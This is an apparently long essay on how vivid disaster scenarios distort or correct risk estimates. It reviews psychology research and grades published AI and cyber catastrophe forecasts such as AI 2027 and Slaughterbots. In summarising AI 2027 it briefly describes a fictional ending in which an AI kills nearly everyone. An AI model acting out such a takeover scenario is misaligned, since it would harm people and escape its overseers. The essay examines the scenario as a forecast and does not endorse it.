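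Trying to imagine something can also make it seem less likely. In a 1985 experiment by Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, some people tried to picture having a disease with vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver. They then thought themselves less likely to catch it than people who had only read the description. The effect of imagining an event seems to depend on how easily people can picture it.

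These imagination studies are old, and Carroll's election experiment seems to have no published direct replication, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the effect holds for disasters, it should raise people's probability estimates for event B more than for less visible failures. Taxis crashing at a junction are easier to picture than a fault in the software that balances a power grid, even though forecasters thought infrastructure errors were a more likely source of event A than transport accidents.

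### Support theory

In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a theory that covers many of these results. According to support theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can receive different ones. Each description H has some support, s(H), which is the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. When people compare H with an alternative K, they judge its probability as

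P(H, K) = s(H)/(s(H) + s(K))

If someone splits H into two separate possibilities, H₁ and H₂, the total support stays the same or grows:

s(H) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂)

Tversky and Koehler asked students about the causes of death in the United States. Students who judged "natural causes" as a single category estimated 58%, while the estimates from those who judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately added up to 73%.

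Suppose that "an AI disaster by 2035" has a support of 2 and "no AI disaster by 2035" has a support of 8. The judged probability of a disaster is 2/10, or 20%. If someone splits the disaster into a cyberattack, a grid failure, a military error and anything else, and its total support rises to 4, the probability becomes 4/12, or 33%, although nobody has learned anything about the world. If someone instead lists ways that companies and regulators might prevent a disaster, and this raises the support for "no AI disaster" from 8 to 12, the probability falls from the original 20% to 2/14, or 14%. A campaigner and a company could therefore move the same audience's estimates in opposite directions without saying anything false.

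The formula also predicts that when people judge several scenarios one at a time, their probabilities can add up to more than 100%. Suppose exactly one of three scenarios must happen, and each has a support of 2 when someone describes it. The other two would have a combined support of 4 if described separately, but get only 3 when lumped together as "anything else". Each scenario then receives a probability of 2/(2+3), or 40%, and the three probabilities add up to 120%.

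Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports this kind of excess among experts. After specialists worked through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan at his request, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to well over 1. The effect was strongest among those he called foxes, who draw on many ideas and usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea. Foxes can see how almost any story might come true, so they gave too much probability to too many of them. The exercises did not make the experts' forecasts more accurate.

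### Failures that nobody mentions

Stories can also correct a judgement that is too low, because people give little weight to failures that a description leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein demonstrated this in 1978 with a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full tree had six main branches, which covered the battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief such as vandalism, and a seventh for "all other problems". People estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

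Other people saw a tree with three of the main branches removed. The instructions told them that the tree probably did not cover every possibility, so they should have moved the missing failures into "all other problems". Slovic and colleagues give the results:

| Who answered | Branches removed | Expected share for "other" | Actual share for "other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
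| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The expected shares come from the answers of people who saw the full tree, because the researchers were testing consistency, not knowledge of real breakdowns. The students with the first shortened tree moved only 16% of the missing failures into "other" and gave most of the rest to the branches they could see. The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, moved 41%. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but did not fully adjust.

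In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. This is worrying for safety engineers because leaving out causes made the whole system look more reliable. *Fault Trees Sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012, a reprint of the original study) also reports that people rated a branch as more important when it was presented as two, as support theory would later predict.

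People may have had a defensible reason for assigning so little probability to "other". Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may not have thought of the missing causes. They may have found the categories ambiguous and counted a starter problem, for example, as a battery problem. Or they may have trusted whoever drew the tree to include the important causes. That trust would be reasonable for a fault tree in a car manual, but much less so for one covering a new kind of AI agent, whose designers have not yet seen most of the ways it can fail.

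Experience can also limit what people imagine. The geographer Robert Kates, whom Slovic and colleagues quote, found in the 1960s that people living on flood plains had trouble imagining floods that had never happened. They treated the worst recent flood as roughly the worst they needed to worry about. A company whose autonomous taxis have done nothing worse than stop in the wrong place could similarly underestimate how serious a failure might be.

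### When a story should change the number

Whether a scenario corrects or distorts a forecast depends largely on which routes to failure the forecaster had already counted. If an engineer had left power cuts out of event B's fault tree, they could learn of the missing route from a story about one, and should accept the resulting thirteenfold increase in the estimate. The amount added should equal the probability of the new route, regardless of how gripping the story is.

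A forecaster who starts from accident records, by contrast, may count the same risk twice by reading about a power cut and adding its probability to the total. The 20% to 40% range for event A is based on counts of all past disasters in a class, whatever their cause, so it already allows for some failures that nobody foresaw. The story should raise the estimate only if it describes something the record could not contain, such as a failure that spreads between AI agents that did not exist when most of the record was made.

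Judgments of risk are also likely to be distorted when only some of the possible stories get told. A newspaper that describes ten taxi disasters and no grid failures gives readers a poor guide to the relative risks, even if every story is realistic. Slovic and colleagues describe how scientists working on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, came to regret publicising its remote risks in the 1970s. The scarier scenarios drew the most publicity, and in much of the debate people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. Still, the scientists were right to mention a risk they could not rule out.

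### Probability and concern

Probability is how likely a disaster is, while concern is how much people worry about it and want someone to act. The two can reasonably differ. A 1% chance of losing a city deserves more concern than a 50% chance of a traffic jam because the harm is much greater.

In 2002, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that when an outcome provokes strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. He called this "probability neglect". He drew on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people how much they would pay to avoid a risk. When the chance rose from 1% to 99%, the typical amount rose from $1 to $18 for avoiding a $20 loss, but only from $7 to $10 for avoiding a painful electric shock.

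Sunstein also asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk of either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. The average amounts for the two risks differed by much less than a factor of ten, and a gruesome description of the cancer tended to raise them.

Someone who neglects probability would want the same precautions against event B whether its chance was 1 in 650 or 1 in 15,000. To test for neglect, we have to change the probability and see whether the person's concern changes, because being very worried about an unlikely event isn't enough to show it. Event A is a poor example of probability neglect, since estimates of around 30% are high enough to justify serious concern even without vivid stories.

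#### Experiments with AI stories

Critics often complain that warnings about AI catastrophe draw attention away from harms AI causes now, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI threatening humanity's existence. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

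The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce worry about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was borderline significant after correction for multiple tests, and the third and largest experiment did not reproduce it. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

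Hoes and Gilardi originally asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a harm, but they noticed that this combined two different questions. They added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. People rated the impact of existential and present harms about equally, so present harms worried them more mainly because they seemed more likely, which is some evidence against complete probability neglect.

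The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which reading about one danger makes people care less about another. They are weaker evidence about politics, because a parliament has limited time and may have to choose between dangers that people can both rate highly on a questionnaire.

A longer and more personal presentation may have a larger effect. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard talk in which Soares argued that advanced AI could wipe out humanity and Kestin then put counterarguments to him. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the probability of extinction or a similar loss of human control rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Concern had little room to rise, since 93% already agreed before the talk that reducing the risk should be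 a global priority. Afterwards, 96% agreed.

The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates most, by an average of 12 percentage points, and their confidence also rose most. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates. This fits the idea that a story changes the minds of people who had not considered its subject before, but does not show whether their estimates became more accurate. The audience chose to attend, there was no comparison group, and some people may have given higher numbers because they had just spent an hour with a speaker who hoped to persuade them.

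More extreme stories do not always cause more concern. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the messages dealt with harms close to home, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they were looking for messages that cause concern, whether or not those messages improve estimates of the risk.

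### Reducing the distortion

Small changes to a question can prevent many conjunction errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. The second percentage cannot be higher than the first, but 65% of the students gave a higher figure for it. The error rate fell to 31% when students first estimated the percentage of men over 55, to 25% when the question instead asked for numbers out of 100 men, and to 11% with both changes.

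A forecaster could ask about event B in the same way. Out of a million possible versions of 2029, in how many does a taxi update kill 50 people in one city, and in how many of those does a power cut play a part? The improvement might be smaller, because imaginary years are harder to count than the men in the health survey.

Imagining a different outcome also helps. In 1995 Edward Hirt and Keith Markman reported that people who had explained one outcome became less biased towards it after explaining another plausible one. After reading a disaster story, a forecaster could describe how the company stops the fleet after two crashes. But people can raise the probability of each new story without lowering the others, as Tetlock's experts did. Forecasters should therefore list outcomes that cannot happen together, include "something else", and make the probabilities add up to 100%.

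Training can teach these habits fairly quickly. In a four-year forecasting tournament, Chang and colleagues compared trained forecasters with untrained ones. The training took less than an hour a year. Some of it covered reference classes and averaging, and some taught people to construct scenarios, question their assumptions and keep their probabilities consistent. The trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better. The textbook chapter *Better forecasting* calls this a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their decisions. The tournament's questions were mostly about political and economic events in the near future, so the result does not show that an hour of training would help anyone tell a 1 in 650 chance of event B from a 1 in 15,000 chance.

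## How published disaster scenarios have fared

Vivid stories can make a disaster seem more likely than it is, but some do come true. To compare published scenarios fairly, we can record for each one what the author claimed would happen, by when and with what probability, and what actually happened. Many well-known warnings, including Wooldridge's, leave out the date, the probability or both.

### "Cyber Pearl Harbor"

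Since 1991, American officials and security experts have warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", a surprise attack through computer networks as shocking as Japan's 1941 attack on the US fleet there. In October 2012, Defense Secretary Leon Panetta described attackers derailing trains, contaminating city water supplies and shutting down the power grid across much of the country. He gave no date or probability. *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, a 2019 study of these warnings by Sean Lawson and Michael Middleton, finds that they always presented the attack as imminent.

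No attack on that scale has hit the United States in the 35 years since 1991. By the rule of three, this record rules out a steady rate above about 9% a year at 95% confidence. It is good evidence against the claim that an attack was always imminent, but poor evidence against a risk of 2% a year, which would have given the country a 49% chance of avoiding an attack for all 35 years. The officials gave no probabilities, so we cannot tell which level of risk they meant.

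Whether a cyber Pearl Harbor has happened also depends on how the term is defined. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours. In 2017, the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. Under a definition based on surprise and cost, a cyber Pearl Harbor might already have happened, though not to the United States. No cyberattack anywhere has met a definition that requires thousands of deaths.

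Lawson mainly objects that the warnings directed attention to the wrong threat. Russia's operation during the 2016 US election used stolen emails and propaganda and did not attack the power grid. In *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor?*, an article for the defence news site C4ISRNET, Lawson and Middleton (2019) expect the next serious attack to differ from the familiar scenarios too. They add that relying on the metaphor could make other threats harder to recognise and respond to.

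They are right that the scenarios did not describe what happened in 2016. It is harder to show that the scenarios caused the poor response, because a government can prepare for both blackouts and propaganda. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that frightening AI headlines distract individual readers from other harms, but a security agency has limited staff and may have to choose which threats to prepare for.

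The metaphor has since spread to AI. *It's going to take a catastrophic event for AI safety* (Cuthbertson, 2025) describes a 2021 blog post by Mario Herger, a technology trend researcher, about an "AI Pearl Harbor". Herger set the threshold at an attack in which AI kills thousands of people or steals hundreds of billions of euros from a government, but he gave no deadline. In 2025 he told Cuthbertson that the worst outcome was "very unlikely, but likelier than experts would tell you", which is consistent with almost any outcome.

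### The film *Slaughterbots*

In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, released the short film *Slaughterbots* with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In it, a company shows off tiny drones that find and kill people without a human operator. Unknown attackers then use swarms of them to murder politicians and students. Russell appears at the end to say that the technology already exists and needs only to be combined and made smaller. The film was part of a campaign for a treaty against such weapons, and it gave no date or probability for the attacks it depicted.

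Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, replied in *IEEE Spectrum* the following month. He argued that the plot needed four doubtful assumptions:

- Governments mass-produce the drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- Nobody has an effective defence.
- Governments fail to keep the drones away from terrorists.
- Terrorists are able to launch a large, coordinated attack.

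Russell and three colleagues replied to Scharre in the same magazine in January 2018. They thought mass production was likely without a treaty, the defences he had in mind were unproven, and terrorists had often obtained military weapons. They also argued that autonomy removes the need for a large organisation, because a few people could launch large numbers of weapons that need no individual operators.

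If each of Scharre's assumptions had an even chance of being true, given the ones before it, the plot would have about a 6% chance of happening. That estimate may be too low, because mass production would make theft easier and give any thieves more weapons. A government could also use the drones against its own citizens without any terrorists being involved. Scharre's list is therefore a good test of the film's plot, but a weaker test of the broader prediction that autonomous drones will someday massacre civilians.

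Events since then have supported parts of both arguments. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used drones capable of attacking without a link to an operator, but it did not establish that any drone had chosen its own target and killed someone. *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, a 2026 essay, attributes 80% of casualties in the war in Ukraine to small drones, but says that people still pilot most of them directly and leave only the last part of the attack to AI.

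The film was right that small, cheap drones would become deadly. Its central event, a peacetime massacre of civilians by autonomous swarms, does not appear to have happened as of December 2026. Human pilots in a war between two states have done most of the killing with such drones.

Some forecasters still expect a version of the film's story. In *Will "slaughterbots" kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict*, Wombat asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether this would happen by 2035. In December 2024, the median answer from 53 forecasters was 68%. If the deaths must come from a single attack, this is a special case of event A, to which LEAP's experts gave only about 31% by the same year, so at least one group's estimate is badly wrong. The Metaculus forecasters chose to answer this question, and the word "slaughterbots" in its title may have attracted people who already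 took the idea seriously.

#### Ability and motive

*Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* makes a broader prediction than the film. It calls cheap swarms of killer drones "inevitable" and treats the question of whether they arrive in 5, 10 or 15 years as much less important than being prepared. Strictly, this is a forecast about what weapons people will be able to get. The chance that someone uses them for a massacre is

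P(available) × P(someone wants a massacre, given availability) × P(they choose drones, given both)

Most of the essay is about the first factor, but commenters questioned the other two. They argued that armies nearly always want to hit some people and spare others, and that anyone who wants to kill at random already has cheaper and simpler ways to do it. Such people are also rare.

The essay's author replied that terrorists and states hoping to deter a stronger enemy might still want indiscriminate drones. A state could build them for deterrence and never use them, so the prediction about availability could come true without a massacre. The commenters' objection is incomplete, because attackers do not always choose the cheapest method. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent years and a great deal of money making nerve gas before its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. The commenters' objection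 is a reason to think a drone massacre less likely, but nobody has estimated how much less.

#### Two questions with deadlines

Metaculus once asked its users whether a drone would kill anyone in the United States, which is an example of a checkable question about drones. The question ran to the end of 2018, and 194 forecasters gave a combined probability of 15%. Nobody was killed, so the question resolved as "no".

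The second question, Metaculus' *Will an aerial drone terrorist attack result in an injury or death* (2024), opened in March 2024 and covered the United States up to the end of 2025. The forecast was 4% when 55 people had answered and 7% when 90 had. No drone terrorist attack appears to have injured anyone there during that period, so under the question's wording the answer should be "no".

Two results provide very little evidence about the forecasters' accuracy, but they could still contribute to a long record. *Slaughterbots* cannot be added to such a record because it sets no date by which its scenario could be judged wrong.

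### Guesses about the first AI disaster

Gizmodo's 2013 article *How Much Longer Before Our First AI Catastrophe?* put the first true AI catastrophe "several decades off" and expected the world's connected infrastructure to be vulnerable by the 2040s, if not sooner. The possible causes included power grids, nuclear plants, financial markets, factories, military equipment and self-driving vehicles, including aircraft, but the article gave no probability for any of them.

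The article allows for so many possible causes that almost any large software disaster in the 2040s would seem to confirm it. A decade without one would not refute it, since a vulnerable system may never fail. The claim that a catastrophe was several decades off is easier to test, and it may already be wrong, because the Lion Air crash came only five years later. The article counted a narrow algorithm "run amok" as a possible AI catastrophe, which could describe the 737 MAX's MCAS software. A defender could reply that software following fixed rules is not AI, and the article did not define AI precisely enough to settle this.

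In his June 2025 blog post *The first big AI disaster is yet to happen*, Goedecke considered only language models. He thought the first disaster would probably involve an AI agent, because an agent can act without a person carrying out each step. His best guess was an AI version of Robodebt, the Australian scheme that automatically issued false welfare debts and contributed to suicides. A government or company might connect an agent to a system for debts, healthcare or housing, and the agent might wrongly deny people healthcare cover or evict them.

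Goedecke offered two precedents but no date or probability. The first mass-casualty railway disaster came 17 years after the first public passenger locomotive entered service, and the first mass-casualty airline disaster came 11 years after the first passenger flight. Counting the same intervals from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would put the first language-model disaster between 2033 and 2039.

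That calculation would be a weak forecast. It uses only two technologies, both chosen because they had disasters. It also measures time in years, but exposure would be a better measure because people adopted chatbots much faster than they adopted railways. The starting point is doubtful too, because other language models were publicly available before ChatGPT.

Goedecke's prediction is still unresolved, and people might not recognise the event if it happened. An AI version of Robodebt could make thousands of wrong decisions over several years and do as much harm as a plane crash, but it might never count as a disaster under criteria that require a single event.

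### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is the best test so far of a detailed AI scenario. It describes, almost month by month, how a fictional company called OpenBrain automates AI research in 2027 and builds AI far more capable than any person. In one of its two endings, companies and governments race ahead and the AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, they slow down and people keep control.

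Unlike the makers of *Slaughterbots*, Kokotajlo and colleagues said their goal was "predictive accuracy". They based *AI 2027* on extrapolated trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In a footnote quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, they said they hoped the events would not happen.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, accepts in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that adding detail makes a claim less likely to be true, but he values detail for giving people specific hypotheses to examine. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, acknowledges in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* that the probability of exactly this scenario is "extremely small". A fair assessment therefore has to grade the scenario's claims separately.

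#### Why 2027?

The year in the title was the authors' most likely year, or mode. Their medians, the dates by which they gave an even chance, were later. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and smaller probabilities to each later year. The mode is 2027, but the running total does not pass 50% until 2029, and the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that 2027 is the wrong year.

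*Comments on AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's authors, explains that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the team began. He later changed it to 2028, but the team kept the original date, partly because changing the story would have taken a lot of work. Each author still gave at least a 20% chance of reaching the milestone by 2027, and Kokotajlo gave nearly 50%. *Comments on AI 2027* also acknowledges that the team might lose credibility if superhuman AI coders had not arrived by then.

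*Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI, calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth". Wars, scandals and new laws will interrupt real events, and MIRI expected such surprises to slow progress more than speed it up. But adding any particular surprise would have made the scenario less likely, so the most probable single scenario can contain fewer surprises than almost any real future.

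In November 2025 the authors added a note to the website explaining the difference between their mode and their medians. By then, many readers had probably taken the title as a prediction with a deadline.

#### The authors' grades

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's first nine months with actual events. They concluded that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the 65% figure to about 75%.

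The predictions in *AI 2027* varied in accuracy. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on a standard coding test by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. It predicted annual revenue of $18 billion for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. OpenAI's value reached the predicted $500 billion in October instead of June. The scenario also put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, later judged the real gap to be zero to two months.

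The overall pace depends on how the results are averaged. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven were about computing power. The authors preferred to average by category, which gave the lower figure. Choosing the less flattering method is to their credit, though they were still assessing their own predictions.

If progress from April 2025 had continued at 65% of the scenario's speed, reaching the events it set at the start of 2027 would have taken about 32 months instead of 21, and reaching those at the end of 2027 would have taken about 51 instead of 33. The events of 2027, the scenario's most dramatic year, would then have run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, they would have run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028.

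Kokotajlo's own forecasts moved further than that, first later and then earlier:

| When he forecast | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the project | Scenario's main timeline | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Scenario's main timeline | 2028 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated coding | Late 2029 |
| First-quarter 2026 update | Automated coding | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | By the end of 2028 |
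| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The rows are only roughly comparable because their milestones differ. Automated coding means that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for code. A superhuman AI researcher could replace all of the company's human researchers as well. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also moved Eli Lifland's median for automated coding from early 2032 to mid-2030, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier again.

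The largest change came in November. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast was plausible. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI's own contribution had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. The group now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

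This does not contradict the 75% figure, which covers many measures up to July, but it shows how much a verdict can depend on when it is made. In January 2026, a critic could have pointed out that the lead author no longer expected events to follow the scenario's dates. Ten months later, the authors gave their update a title saying that 2027 looked right after all.

The update also showed that the group had erred in the other direction, by forecasting progress that was too slow. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had also underestimated the previous 18 months of progress, while AI company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. *AI 2027* predicted faster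 progress in 2025 than occurred, but it may still have been closer than many of the forecasts that critics preferred.

These grades, which rely on measures such as revenue and coding scores, can show whether AI is advancing at the predicted speed, but not whether a superhuman AI would try to kill people or whether anyone would stop it. The evidence so far supports the scenario much more as a forecast of progress than as a forecast of catastrophe.

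#### Criticisms and replies

A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the model behind the scenario's dates. The model tracked the length of task, in human working time, that AI could complete with 80% reliability. In one version, the first doubling of that length took 4.5 months and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for an unlimited number of doublings is then

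4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months

AI would therefore handle tasks of infinite length in less than four years, whatever its starting ability. Even an AI that could at first manage only a billionth of a second of work would get there by the same date. titotal argued that there was little evidence for this curve and that a polished website made the model look more rigorous than it was.

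Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted several corrections and paid titotal $500. They agreed that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary but defended using judgement where data were missing. They also said that superhuman coders by 2027 remained a serious possibility and that they knew of no better model. Their reply answers the charge that the conclusion was absurd, but titotal was right about the curve. Fast progress in 2026 does not show that the curve was well chosen, since a poor model can still produce an accurate date.

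In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Jessica Dai and Saffron Huang objected to the scenario's form, arguing that the smooth story makes it hard to tell which claims the authors stand behind. Dai expected the authors to reply, if a predicted event failed to happen, that the general trend was still consistent. Huang complained that the story made the future seem inevitable and gave readers little idea of how they could change it.

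Dai's prediction was partly right. Describing progress as "65% of the pace" does turn missed dates into slower progress along the same path. But the group also published its quantitative predictions and results in a spreadsheet, so readers can see the misses and grade the predictions themselves. Kokotajlo told Huang that recommendations for what people could do would come later and would make more sense once people understood where events were heading. The group published a policy plan, *AI 2040*, in 2026. Huang thought it would have been better to release the scenario and the plan together.

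The computer scientist Ben Recht argues more generally, in jasmi.news's summary, that forecasts and expert surveys mix evidence with advocacy because people frame them to advance their own goals. Kokotajlo replies to this kind of objection by saying that he and his colleagues wrote down their best guess without a particular lesson in mind. Their motives matter less once a claim has a date and a number, because an advocate's prediction of $18 billion in revenue is as easy to check as anyone else's. But motives can still affect which futures people choose to write about, and grading a scenario will not reveal the ones they left out.

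### How hindsight selects the winners

Suppose that 500 people each publish a different disaster scenario, and each scenario independently has a 1% chance of coming true. We should expect about five to come true, and the chance that at least one does is more than 99%. After a disaster, journalists will look for someone who predicted it and will probably find one. That person may deserve no more credit than the roughly 495 people whose scenarios did not come true and were forgotten.

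A long scenario can look accurate or inaccurate depending on which of its claims are cited. If it contains 60 claims, each with a 30% chance of being right, about 18 should be right. An admirer could list the best ten, and a critic could list ten of the roughly 42 that were wrong.

Kokotajlo's reputation rests partly on his 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. *AI 2027* lists some of that scenario's successes, including export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, and says it also got many things wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* compares the 2021 scenario to a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the following four years. Luck is a less convincing explanation here than in the example of 500 writers, because very few people published such detailed scenarios in 2021. Kokotajlo thinks dozens of others could have done as well but were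 too busy to write a scenario. To know how much credit he deserves, we would still need the full list of claims and some idea of how surprising each was in 2021.

Authors can also gain credit by changing the claim after the event. Someone who warned of a cyber Pearl Harbor can point to NotPetya, and a supporter of *Slaughterbots* can point to the war in Ukraine. Both could fairly claim to have identified a trend. But if they had asked for money to protect cities from the particular attack they described, being right about the trend would not show that the money was well spent. A forecaster can avoid this confusion by giving the trend and the event separate probabilities in advance.

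### Warnings that change what happens

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the warning may have been wrong, or it may have led people to prevent the disaster. In the 1990s, programmers warned that computers storing years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and few serious failures followed. Countries that had spent much less, such as Italy, also had few problems, which suggests that some of the work was unnecessary. But those countries also benefited from software that others had already repaired, so the comparison doesn't show how serious the failures would have been if nobody had made repairs.

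It is even harder to find a comparison for a "cyber Pearl Harbor". Power companies may have improved their defences after years of warnings, but attackers may also have had no wish to start a war with the United States. Either could explain why no such attack has happened. Evidence of attacks that defenders stopped would support the first explanation, while signs that capable attackers had access to the grid and did nothing would support the second.

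Warnings can also help cause what they describe. Huang compares AI forecasts with venture capital, where enthusiasm for a product brings in money that makes the product succeed. Kokotajlo told her he did not want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and doubted that *AI 2027* would have much effect on AI companies. She thought he underestimated his influence. The same scenario could have opposite effects, frightening governments into regulation while persuading investors that superhuman AI is close.

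Lifland and colleagues deal with part of this problem by assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown" in their November forecast. If companies do slow down and superhuman AI does not arrive in 2027, the forecast will count as untested rather than wrong. This is fair only if the forecasters define a substantial slowdown in advance.

### Why there is no overall accuracy rate

| Prediction | Deadline | Probability | Result by December 2026 |
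|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Pearl Harbor, since 1991 | None | None | No attack on that scale in the US |
| Gizmodo, 2013 | Vulnerable by the 2040s | None | Open |
| *Slaughterbots*, 2017 | None | None | Trend right, event apparently absent |
| Metaculus, US drone death | End of 2018 | 15% | No |
| Herger, 2021 | None | None | Has not happened |
| Metaculus, US drone terrorism | End of 2025 | 4% to 7% | Apparently no |
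| Wombat, 50 deaths | 2035 | 68% | Open |
| *AI 2027*, superhuman coders | End of 2027 | At least 20% from each author | Open |
| Goedecke, 2025 | None | None | Has not happened |
| *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, 2026 | Perhaps 5, 10 or 15 years | "Inevitable" | Open |

None of the predicted disasters has happened, but this does not show that the predictions failed, because several deadlines have not arrived and several predictions have no deadline. Forecasters gave low probabilities on the two Metaculus questions whose deadlines have passed, so a "no" counts in their favour.

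The list is also far from a random sample, because it contains predictions that people found interesting enough to discuss. Nobody knows how many others have been forgotten. The entries are not independent either, since three concern drone attacks on civilians and the first row covers hundreds of warnings that would all come true if one large cyberattack happened.

Grading every prediction a forecaster makes can produce a meaningful success rate. The State of AI Report, an annual review from an investment firm, publishes about ten predictions each year and grades all of them the next. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for those partly right.

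Even this figure is hard to interpret, because the authors grade themselves and a success rate doesn't reflect how difficult the predictions were. Getting 48% right would be impressive if informed people had given each prediction a 20% chance, but poor if they had given each one 90%. Most of the predictions also concern ordinary developments in AI, so the rate would be weak evidence of how well the same authors can predict a disaster.

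## Using scenarios without treating them as predictions

A disaster story can be useful even if nobody knows how likely it is and it never comes true. It can reveal a route to failure that an analysis has missed, as a story about a power cut would have done for event B's first fault tree. City officials could use the same story to check who would order a taxi fleet to stop, and whether the order would get through. The story only has to be possible and detailed enough for people to work out what would happen next.

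*Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the US 9/11 Commission's report, blames the attacks of 11 September 2001 partly on a failure of imagination, although the use of airliners as weapons was, in the commission's words, "imaginable, and imagined". In August 1999, FAA analysts considered a suicide hijacking but judged it unlikely because it would give the hijackers no chance to negotiate for the release of prisoners. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas crashed into the Pentagon, but they dropped the idea, partly because it seemed too unrealistic.

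In 1998 a White House official ran a paper exercise in which terrorists loaded a business jet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but would need the president to decide the rules for using force, and there was no procedure for asking him. The exercise exposed this gap in the country's defences without anyone having to estimate the chance of such an attack, though it ended with no clear solution.

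The commission therefore wanted the government to make imagination routine. Intelligence analysts already had a method for this, developed after Pearl Harbor. They imagined how a surprise attack might happen, worked out what signs would precede it, looked for them, and prepared defences against the most dangerous possibilities. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center did not apply this method to attacks using aircraft. The commission believed that if the Center had, analysts would soon have seen that the attackers needed a pilot who could fly a large jet and was willing to die.

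Important warnings are easier to recognize in hindsight. The official who ran the 1998 exercise testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more theory among at least tens of thousands of reported threats. No government can prepare for all of them, so it needs some way to choose which ones to prepare for.

### Possibilities and probabilities

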